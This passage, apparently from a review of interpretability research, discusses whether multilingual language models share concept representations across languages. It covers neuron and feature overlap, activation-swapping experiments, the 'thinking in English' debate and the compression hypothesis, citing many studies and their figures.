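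Some of the rise and fall depends on how researchers calculate the average. Harrasse and colleagues gave more weight to features that fire more often. If a layer had one fully multilingual feature that fires on 1% of tokens and one English-only feature that fires on 19%, the plain average of their scores would be 0.5, but the weighted average would be 0.05. In the late layers, a few features fire on more than half of all tokens in their language, so these features may account for much of the fall.

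The entropy score also depends on the choice of texts. Harrasse and colleagues calculated it once from the 100 sequences on which each feature fired most strongly and once from a large general sample. Both scores rose and fell through the layers, but the general sample gave higher scores, particularly in the earliest layers. Many features there respond strongly to one token and weakly to a few unrelated tokens, which makes them look more multilingual than they are. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score from the general sample jumped at the last layer, and they suspect that weakly active features in the transcoder caused this.

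They also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language were also specific to English. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each. The entropy results don't rely on this calculation.

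The peak can also shift depending on how many languages a feature must cover to count as shared. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that features shared by at least 9 of 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Features shared by 2 to 8 languages were distributed across layers much like features specific to one language.

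### Do the same neurons detect the same concept?

Entropy doesn't show whether a feature means the same thing in each language. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tested this for specific concepts by measuring how well each neuron in BLOOM-560M could detect them. For a concept such as "earthquake", they collected English sentences that contained it and others that didn't, and translated them all with a translation model. They then ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron and calculated its average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. For example, if three sentences contain the concept and they rank first, second and fifth, the average precision is

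$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{5}\right)\approx 0.87$$

This gives every neuron a skill score for each concept in each language. If $x_m$ is neuron $m$'s score in Spanish and $y_m$ its score in Chinese, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ over all neurons, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})(y_m-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (y_m-\bar{y})^2}}$$

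The correlation is high when neurons that detect the concept well in Spanish also tend to detect it well in Chinese. A neuron only has to distinguish the same sentences in both languages, even if it fires more strongly in one.

Riemenschneider and Frank calculated these correlations for 200 concepts and many language pairs. The correlations tended to be higher between languages that share a script. But they were also high among Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related languages with different scripts, so shared spelling can't be the whole explanation.

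They also took the 500 neurons that best detected each concept in each language, and found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them. BLOOM-560M has roughly 100,000 neurons to choose from, so two random sets of 500 would share only about 0.5%. Measured as intersection over union, the same overlap of a sixth is 0.09, because the two sets share about 83 of their 917 distinct neurons. Overlap figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

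Skilled neurons were also common in the early layers, but there they mostly differed between languages, presumably because they respond to particular words. The overlap between languages was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. This supports the results from features without relying on an autoencoder or transcoder.

The method can still link a neuron to a concept it doesn't represent. Sentences about earthquakes often mention Japan or a magnitude, and translations keep these details. A neuron that responds to place names might score well for "earthquake" in every language. Riemenschneider and Frank used each neuron's highest activity in the sentence, so a single place name could give the whole sentence a high value.

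### Same subspace, same direction, same answer

Two languages can also share directions that no single neuron represents. Suppose a model stores the hours of the day as positions on a circle. In English, 12 is at 0 degrees, 1 is at 30 degrees, and 3 is at 90 degrees. In French, every hour is 90 degrees further round. The two languages share a subspace because they use the same circle, but their states for three o'clock are at right angles. The cosine similarity of those states is therefore 0, whereas it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. Decoding the English state for 3 with the French positions would give 12, an error of three hours.

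If French were only one hour further round, the cosine would be 0.87, but reading the English state for 3 as French would still give 2 instead of 3. Two languages can therefore share a subspace without having similar directions, and even when their directions are similar, one language's states may not be read correctly in the other.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, a later paper by Riemenschneider and Frank, applied all three tests to small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages. The languages shared no tokens, and nothing in the training data indicated which numbers in one language corresponded to which in the other.

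For each language, the researchers averaged the model's final states for each answer $c$ and subtracted the language's overall average, which gives a vector $s(c)$. They then found the eight directions along which these vectors varied most. If the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are those directions for the two languages, the subspace overlap is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i\left(B_1^{\top}B_2\right)$$

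where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The test of direction is the average cosine between corresponding answers:

$$\frac{1}{113}\sum_{c=0}^{112}\cos\left(s_1(c),s_2(c)\right)$$

To measure direct readability, the researchers gave the model a problem in one language and looked only at its scores for the other language's number tokens. They counted the reading as correct if the right number had the highest score.

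| Test | Trained on addition only | Trained on addition and finding the larger number | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Cosine of corresponding answers | 0.02 | 0.84 | About 0 |
| Answers readable in the other language | 1.1% | 12.5% | 0.9% |

The models trained only on addition passed the subspace test and failed the other two. Removing the directions found in one language almost eliminated correct answers in the other, so both languages depended on the shared subspace. But the models did not represent any individual number, such as 17, the same way in both languages.

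Addition alone doesn't determine which numbers in one language correspond to which in the other. If every input in one language moves the same distance round the circle and every answer moves twice as far, all the sums remain correct. Finding the larger of two numbers rules out such a shift because it depends on the numbers' ordinary order. Subtraction determines the match only for zero, which is the answer whenever a number is subtracted from itself. In models trained on subtraction alone, zero could be read correctly across languages 78% of the time and the other numbers about 1% of the time. The average over all 113 numbers was 1.8%, which almost completely hides the result for zero.

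The tests of direction and readability were also better guides to what the models could do. The researchers trained a classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to 1, then tested it in the other. It was right 49% of the time with models that had learned only addition (guessing would give 50%), and 77% of the time with models that had also learned to find the larger number. A high subspace overlap in a large language model is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts, although natural languages have names, loanwords and translated passages that can help to match meanings.

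### Why cosine similarity can be misleading

Subtracting each language's average before calculating the cosine matters because the states of language models often have a large component in common. This component crowds them into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

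Cosine similarity can be high even between unrelated sentences. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between Finnish sentences and their English translations rose sharply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and fell after layer 22. The similarity between Finnish sentences and random English ones followed the same pattern, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of a shared representation of meaning.

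Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, calculated four measures of sharing for 21 models. In the models they describe in most detail, the average cosine between random states was between 0.86 and 0.99. They compared the measures with cross-lingual transfer, meaning how well a model performs in other languages after further training on a task in English. The table shows three of the measures for some of the models:

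- **Similarity of structure** (CKA) measures whether sentences that have similar states in one language also have similar states in another.
- **Mixing** is the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution of states better than their own, after discarding directions with little variation.
- **Neighbour overlap** (ILO) looks at the five nearest states to each token and measures how often, and how widely, they come from other languages.

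| Model | Similarity of structure | Mixing | Neighbour overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Similarity of structure barely distinguishes OPT, which learned mostly from English, from the multilingual models. The mixing measure gives OPT and XGLM the same score, although XGLM transfers much better. This happens because the measure discards most of the information about which language a token belongs to in some layers of Qwen3-8B and BLOOM-7.1B, where two directions account for 98% of the variation. XGLM's variation is spread over thousands of directions, so the measure keeps that information and XGLM's languages look separate.

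Neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and it was the only one of the four measures still related to transfer after controlling for model size, model family and task. It doesn't use an auxiliary network, and it rises from 0.25 in the smaller BLOOM model to 0.40 in the larger one, which supports the finding that larger models share more. OPT's low score shows that size isn't enough without multilingual training. However, transfer is an imperfect standard because it also depends on other factors, such as how much text in the target language a model was trained on.

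### Can a model keep languages apart and still share concepts?

Some researchers measure separation instead of sharing. Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to identify the language of a token from its state in two multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT. The measure, usable information, is

$$1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y\mid\varnothing)}$$

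where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the classifier's remaining uncertainty about the language $Y$ when it sees the state $X$, and $H(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is its uncertainty when it sees nothing. The score rose with depth in both models. Basirat concluded that they develop a separate feature space for each language.

This seems to contradict Riemenschneider and Frank, who found that a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language fell between layers 5 and 14 of BLOOM-560M, then rose again. Basirat used a larger BLOOM model and a different set of languages. Basirat's classifier also had a hidden layer, so it could detect patterns that Riemenschneider and Frank's linear one would miss.

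But even if a classifier can identify the language perfectly at every layer, the concepts could still be shared. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one for meaning and one for language, so that "small" is (3, 0) and "petit" is (3, 1). A classifier could identify the language from the second number, while the first would be the same for both words. A model that has to reply in French needs to keep track of the language in some way like this.

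Basirat also found that a word's language and part of speech were easier to identify together from deeper layers, and took this as evidence that grammar is organised separately within each language. This finding has the same alternative explanation, because a state that holds language and part of speech in separate places would also pass the test. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to recognise nouns in English and see whether it also recognises them in French.

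## Do shared features do the work in every language?

A feature can fire on "small", "petit" and "小" without helping to choose the next word in any of the three languages. Measuring how much features overlap across languages can't rule this out, so researchers change features or states taken from one language and check whether the output in another changes in the right way. It does in most of these experiments, although English keeps some advantages.

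### Swapping the parts of "the opposite of small"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs were very similar. Features for opposites and for small size, which respond in many languages, activated "say large" features. Other features tracked the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark, and pushed the output towards a word in that language.

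On this account, the model combines an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. If it represents these separately, changing one should leave the others unchanged.

The researchers changed the operation by suppressing the features for opposites at the last token and activating features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. They changed the operand by replacing the features for small size at the word "small", "petit" or "小" with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Finally, they replaced the early features that detect the language of the text with those for another language, and the model answered the original question in the new language.

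The first two swaps are the best evidence of sharing. If Claude had separate machinery for Chinese opposites, features from an English prompt shouldn't have led it to a suitable Chinese word.

However, the synonym swap started to work only when the researchers set the features to about four times their activity on the English synonym prompt, and they used six times for the experiment. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared operation. But as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, effects at such unnaturally high activity are weak evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the features.

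The features also don't matter equally in each language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of these were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The graphs don't show how "opposite" and "small" lead to "large", because this step seems to work by changing where the model attends.

### Moving a concept without its language

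In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) separated concepts from languages without an auxiliary network. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts that each contained five translated words and a sixth to translate. One prompt might ask the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

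| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the last token's state from an early layer changes nothing, so that state holds neither the output language nor the word yet. From about layer 12 it holds the language, and a few layers later it also holds the concept. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts.

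This result doesn't show that the concept itself is independent of language. The model could have one state for the German word for "book" and another for the Russian word, and a separate way to translate each into Chinese. To test this, the researchers took states for the same concept from prompts in five input languages and averaged them. They then inserted the average where the French word for "lemon" had been. If each state is the sum of a concept part $c$ and a language part $l_i$, the average is

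$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(c+l_i)=c+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}l_i$$

Averaging the states for "book" across languages leaves the concept part intact. If each language had its own unrelated state for "book", the average would be a mixture the model could not translate.

The model wrote the Chinese word for "book" and gave it a higher probability than when the researchers used a state from just one language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so it came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual.

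The averaged states also worked when the researchers inserted them into a different kind of prompt, one that asked for a dictionary definition. The model described the concept about as well as when it saw the word itself. A coherent concept requires this kind of reuse. But the experiments used simple words, mostly for things that one can picture. They didn't cover words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single-word equivalent in English.

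### Features for grammar

Languages mark the plural or the past tense in very different ways, so grammar is a different kind of test. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B. They used sentences in 23 languages, labelled for properties such as number, gender and tense.

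For each property and language, the researchers trained a classifier to read the property from the model's middle layer, then identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced it. For the same property, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so it doesn't seem to require balanced training data.

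The researchers then removed every feature listed for at least two languages. In Llama 3, this lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so this quarter accounts for nearly all of the effect.

These figures are for the classifiers, not for the text the model writes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and it rarely affected other grammatical properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the change for each property and language, and some interventions produced garbled text. A few features that strongly affected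 the classifiers had little effect on the translations, which is a good reason not to rely on the ablation figures alone.

### The same circuit in English and Chinese

A model can share whole circuits across languages, as well as single features. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, compared how BLOOM-560M completes "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" in English and Chinese. They measured how often each attention head made a large contribution. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and a different task in English.

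The heads also played the same roles in both languages. Some detected that one name occurred twice, others reduced attention to that name, and others copied the remaining name to the output.

GPT-2, trained on English, and CPM, trained on Chinese, also have similar circuits, though they share no weights or training text. Training on different languages can therefore produce the same algorithm without any sharing inside a model. BLOOM provides stronger evidence of sharing, because the same attention heads perform the task in both languages.

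Zhang and colleagues also tested a task on which the languages differ. English verbs change in the past tense, as in "walk" and "walked", while the Chinese verbs in their prompts stay the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, some heads copied the verb from earlier in the text, and removing them made the model rank the right verb much lower in both languages. The late MLP layers mattered only in English. Removing them cut the share of prompts on which the right verb ranked first from 58% to 18% in English, but only from about 25% to 24% in Chinese, a difference of roughly one verb out of 62. The model did badly on the Chinese task even before anything was removed, so this is a weaker test than the one with names.

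A model can therefore use the same components for the parts of a task that two languages have in common, and add separate components where one language needs them. Chinese verbs have no past-tense ending, so having extra components to produce one in another language doesn't count against a shared concept.

### How a model chooses the output language

Lindsey and colleagues changed Claude's output language by altering features in the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues found such features in their small models on some prompts, but not in general. They traced the choice of language mainly to the frequently active language-specific features in the last layers.

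When they set these late features to zero for one language and activated those for another, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. To make it the top answer, they usually had to change other features too or try several strengths. The two findings are compatible because the late features get much of their input from early features and from the tokens, so changing either end of this path can change the language.

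It's a separate question whether a model also keeps its languages apart from one another. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 possible pairs, they took words and their translations, subtracted the vectors that the model uses to score them as output, and averaged the differences. This gives a direction from, say, English to French. They measured the overlap between two directions $u$ and $v$ as

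$$\langle u,v\rangle = u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. Dividing by it in this way gives less weight to directions along which all words vary a lot.

Directions with a language in common should overlap. If English, French and Spanish were perpendicular vectors of equal length, the directions from English to French and from English to Spanish would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Most pairs with no language in common had an overlap near zero, as expected if a model can change one language without affecting another.

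Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the pairs that overlap are more informative. These overlaps mostly followed family relationships between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish text. Some overlap came from spelling. German capitalises its nouns, and directions that involved German overlapped with one for capital letters.

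Marinov and colleagues also added these directions to the model's state, which made words in the intended language more likely but gave only limited control over longer text. They studied only languages written in the Latin alphabet, and they examined how a model tells languages apart when it produces words, not how it represents what those words mean.

### What could "thinking in English" mean?

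If a model has shared concepts, they might still be English ones. The averaging experiment can't rule this out, because a model that translated every word for "book" into the English word would also have a common state to average.

People use the phrase "thinking in English" for several claims. A model might translate a French prompt into English words, process them, and translate the result back. It might instead use concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English than to French. Or its concepts might be equally close to both, but have a more direct route to English output.

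Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, began much of this debate with the logit lens. This method takes the state $h^{\ell}$ after a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

$$p^{\ell}=\text{softmax}\left(U h^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the model's output matrix, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed nothing relevant in the first half of the layers. The English word "flower" then became likely, and the Chinese "花" overtook it only near the end. The pattern held for all three sizes of the model. The English word became likely first even when the task was only to repeat a German, French or Russian word. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English and 0.13% in Chinese.

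Wendler and colleagues found that much of Llama's middle-layer state lies in directions that are mostly unrelated to any output word. They therefore think the model works in an abstract concept space closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating into English and starting again from there.

The logit lens can also make a state that modestly favours English look entirely English. If a state gives "flower" a score of 6, "fleur" 4 and "花" 3, with far lower scores for everything else, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The right word in each of the three languages scores far above all other words, but someone who looked only at the top word would classify the state as English.

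Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend a stronger claim in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, that models make key decisions in a space centred on English. They studied four larger models as they wrote whole sentences. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote the French words. No English equivalents appeared before grammatical words such as "le" and "du".

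How often the English equivalent appeared first depended on the model. In Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has the broadest multilingual training. Mandarin gives the clearest figures because it has no words spelled the same as in English, whereas "water" could be Dutch or English.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. Directions computed from English sentences generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that in a universal space, directions from every language should work about equally well. But English sentences might give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept, because the model has seen much more English. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they blended the states for "the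 capital of Canada" in English and another language. The models generally stayed about as accurate while the language of the answer shifted.

How strongly a model appears to favour English depends on the method used to examine it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same internal states in up to 12 models. The logit lens gave the most weight to English. The tuned lens, which first learns to convert a middle-layer state into the final one, gave the most weight to the language of the task. A statistical model of the region that each language's states occupy did the same, though it sometimes gave the most weight to a language that was neither English nor the language of the task.

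Each of these methods can bias the result. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may hide a real intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The statistical model learns from text in each language, so it may mostly detect the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues accept that they can't say which method comes closest to the language model's actual computation, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with.

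Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position that explains much of this disagreement. They think Claude uses multilingual features but has English as its default output. The shared "say large" features often connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Those words depend more on language-specific features. An English quotation mark also suppresses a set of features that would otherwise lower the score of "large" and raise the scores of its equivalents in other languages.

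The logit lens measures this kind of direct connection between a state and the output words, so it would show English in the middle layers even if the features there were fully shared. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues as evidence that English is the default internal representation, but they make the weaker claim that English is the default output.

Researchers could distinguish a shared concept space from an English one by testing a distinction that other languages make and English doesn't. English uses "know" for both facts and people, while French has "savoir" and "connaître", and German has "wissen" and "kennen". Researchers could copy a middle-layer state for "kennen" into a French sentence that allows either verb. If the space is shared, the state would carry the distinction and the model should write "connaître", whereas in an English space the state would carry only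 "know" and the French verb would depend on the rest of the sentence.

None of these studies included that test, but some of their results are relevant. Llama 3's shared gender feature is hard to explain as an English concept, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. The feature may partly reflect words such as "he" and "she", though. Shared features also formed in the small model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without any English, but a model trained mostly on English could work differently. For models trained mostly on English, the evidence supports shared concepts with a bias towards English, especially at the output, more than it supports literal translation.

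### Why models still do worse in other languages

A model can use the same features in every language and still perform better in some languages than in others. It has to convert words into those features and the features back into words, and either step can fail.

The problem can start with tokenization. The balanced tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues used still often split Arabic words into small fragments. The first layers, up to layer 3, reassembled these words instead of processing their meaning. Splitting a word also weakened its connections to the most important groups of features later in the model.

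To see what else was weak, the researchers trained a small model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that raise the probability of words in the new language became stronger. This suggests that the original model often had the shared features it needed but didn't raise the probability of the corresponding words enough.

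The comparison doesn't prove this, since training may change the late layers just because changing them is an easy way to improve predictions. But the researchers also activated groups of the changed features directly, and in their examples this could help the model retrieve the right answer. Their models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the relative importance of these causes may differ in larger models.

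Shared features in the middle of a model can also be too weak in some languages. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, studied maths problems that Gemma-2-9B solved in English but not in languages with less training data. They selected sparse autoencoder features that were prominent in the successful English solutions but not in the failed solutions in the other language. Of the 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, including features for quantity and equality. One had a peak activation of 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean.

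This difference arises partly because the researchers chose features that stood out in English and not in Korean. The better test is to strengthen the features and measure the effect. The table shows accuracy on 311 maths problems, on which Gemma scored 56.9% in English.

| Language | Normal | Selected features strengthened | Random features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
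| Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% |

The selected features closed about 40% of the gap with English in Korean and Vietnamese, and 11% in Thai. The model still mostly wrote in the original language, so it wasn't just switching to English. Suppressing the same features while the model worked in English lowered its score more than suppressing random ones.

These gains are small, however. The model solved 10 more problems in Korean and 3 more in Thai, and in Vietnamese the random features did slightly better than the selected ones. Song and colleagues also chose the features using the model's right and wrong answers on the benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

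The method helped less on psychology questions, where it closed between 2% and 14% of Gemma's gap with English. The largest gap in the study was on school-level maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.2% in English and 15.2% in Swahili. Strengthening the features raised the Swahili score only to 19.6%. Weak reasoning features can't explain most of that gap, and the model may not understand enough Swahili to activate the right features.

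## Does compression explain why languages share representations?

Models come to use many of the same features for "small" and "petit", even though developers don't label training text to show that the words mean the same thing. According to the compression hypothesis, this happens because a model has limited capacity and saves space by storing one shared representation instead of one for each language. Goodfire gives a similar reason for Llama's reuse of its addition neurons. But people use "compression" for several different claims, which don't all predict the same results.

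### Three versions of the hypothesis

Suppose the machinery for handling meaning in one language takes up $M$ units of a model's capacity, and connecting a language to shared machinery takes $c$ units. The cost of $n$ languages is then

$$\text{separate: } nM \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } M + nc$$

If $M$ is 100 and $c$ is 10, two languages cost 200 units separately and 120 together.

In the simplest version of this explanation, models share representations because they have too few parameters to represent each language separately. A model with 150 units of capacity has to share between the two languages, but one with 250 doesn't. A larger model trained on the same text should therefore share less. Adding languages should increase sharing, since ten languages would need 1,000 units separately but only 200 together. Sharing should also increase during training, as the model uses up its spare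 capacity.

In a second version of the compression explanation, training favours simple solutions even when the model has room for complicated ones. Weight decay seems to have this effect in the small addition networks, where it helps bring about grokking. A model with 250 units could then still end up with the 120-unit solution. On this version, a larger model should share at least as much across languages as a smaller one, and sharing could keep growing after the model's predictions have stopped improving.

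The third version is about description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the principle behind it, which scores a model by the number of bits needed to describe the model itself, plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help:

$$L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(\text{data})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L(\theta)$ is the length of their description, and $Q_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the data. A network with billions of weights can have a short description if the weights follow a pattern, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine $L(\theta)$. The score can explain why languages share representations only if training tends to find solutions that score well.

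Description length predicts that rare languages should depend most on sharing. Suppose a model sees so little Swahili that modelling it well would shorten the description of the data by only 60 units. Adding separate machinery that takes 100 units to describe would make the total description longer, but adding a 10-unit connection to shared machinery would make it shorter. When two languages are equally common, separate machinery for each may save more than it adds, but sharing still gives a shorter total description, so equal amounts of text shouldn't prevent sharing.

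| Version | Larger model, same text | Longer training | Two equally common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Less sharing | More sharing, as room runs out | Sharing if room is short |
| Training favours simple solutions | As much sharing, or more | More sharing, possibly very late | Sharing |
| Short description length | No prediction | No prediction without a mechanism | Sharing |

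"Compression" can also refer to a model's internal states instead of its weights. A state that no longer records whether a word was French or English is compressed in this sense, however many weights were used to produce it. Yang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of compression are linked. When a network learns its representations from data, the usual measure of their compression must be corrected for how much the network itself depends on that data, and the description length of the weights puts an upper limit on this correction. The two kinds are still different, and most evidence about languages concerns internal states.

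### How sharing develops during training

Riemenschneider and Frank looked for compression by repeating their measurements of concept-detecting neurons on copies of BLOOM-560M saved during training. At step 1,000, how well a neuron detected a concept in one language was only weakly related to how well it detected that concept in another. This relationship was much stronger by step 400,000. Mutual information, which measures how well the scores in one language predict those in another, increased similarly.

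The model also kept less information about which language it was reading. At step 1,000, a simple classifier could identify the language well from any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had fallen to 57%, and the dip in the middle layers had appeared.

Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 neurons that best detected a concept such as "earthquake" in Spanish text and held them at their typical level for that concept. They then prompted the model with only a start-of-text marker. At training step 10,000, it wrote mostly in Spanish, on topics related to the concept. At step 400,000, the topics were still related, but the text was mostly in English. The neurons had apparently come to represent the concept in general rather than the concept in Spanish. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training text, so the model may write in English by default, even if the neurons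 don't favour it.

Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in the larger BLOOM-7B1 and in a model they trained on 16 languages. All these trends are consistent with compression, but none of the experiments varied capacity while holding the training text fixed, so they can't show that limited capacity caused the languages to share representations.

The change could also have happened without separate Spanish and Chinese concepts merging. Early in training, the neurons that best detected a concept were concentrated in the first layer, where they probably responded to particular words. There is no reason to expect a neuron that detects "terremoto" to detect the Chinese word for earthquake too. If the model learned to represent the meaning only later, its best detectors would become more alike across languages.

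### What happens when a model has too much room

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) varied the capacity of BERT, an older transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They trained it on a simplified English New Testament. To create a second language, they copied the text and replaced every token with a new one. This "Fake-English" has the same grammar and meanings as English but shares no words with it.

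The main score combines four tests of whether the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence in one language is its counterpart in the other. A small BERT scored 0.70, while a model 12 times as wide, with far more parameters than such a short text requires, scored 0.58.

The difference was much greater after the researchers removed features of BERT that link the languages. BERT normally uses the same codes for word positions and the same special tokens for gaps and sentence boundaries in every language. During training, it also sometimes replaces a word with a random one, which can come from the other language.

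| Links between the languages | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| No shared position codes | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| None of the three | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The large models without these links still fitted their training text well. They had enough parameters to learn both languages separately, and apparently did so. This is the most direct support for the idea that models share representations because they have too few parameters to learn each language separately.

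The comparison between the large and small models has weaknesses, though. They differed in learning rate as well as size, with the large model using a lower rate. With all three links in place, the large model matched whole sentences at least as well as the small one and scored lower only because it was worse at matching single words. Most of its matching also appeared late in training, after it had begun to overfit and its predictions on new text were getting worse. A lack of room can't easily explain why a model with so much spare capacity started to match the languages at that point, but a preference for simple solutions might.

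Another of their experiments is a problem for every version of the hypothesis. When the researchers reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence, the small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. Describing reversed English takes only one rule beyond those of English, which is to read backwards. The model could have saved a lot of space by sharing representations, but it learned the two languages separately. Evidently, training also has to be able to find a shared solution, and a large potential saving doesn't guarantee that it will.

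The links between languages matter in natural text too. Dufter and Schütze trained a standard-sized BERT on English, German and Hindi, then used English examples to teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the same task in German, it scored 57% with the three links and 37% without them. Always giving the most common answer would score about 33%. They didn't repeat their comparison of model sizes on natural languages.

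### Why larger models may share more

Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller Anthropic model, and one measure of sharing also rose with size in the BLOOM family. If models shared features mainly because they lacked the capacity for separate ones, we would expect larger models to share less.

One possible reply is that capacity matters only relative to how much a model has to learn. Dufter and Schütze note that it would be hard to build a model with too many parameters for the 104 Wikipedias that multilingual BERT was trained on. A large commercial model may also have limited capacity relative to what it learns. That would explain why it shares representations across languages, but not why it shares more than a smaller model does. For that, its capacity would have to be even more limited than the smaller model's, relative to what each learns, and nobody has shown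 this.

Size could also increase sharing by changing what models learn, which has little to do with saving space. Small models may depend mostly on surface patterns such as common word sequences, which differ between languages. Larger models learn more about what a text means, which translations have in common.

### One dominant language

Sharing would save the most capacity if a model learned two languages that were identical except for their tokens, because it could use the same machinery for everything but the words themselves. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained 85-million-parameter models similar to GPT-2 on such cloned languages, using English books. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

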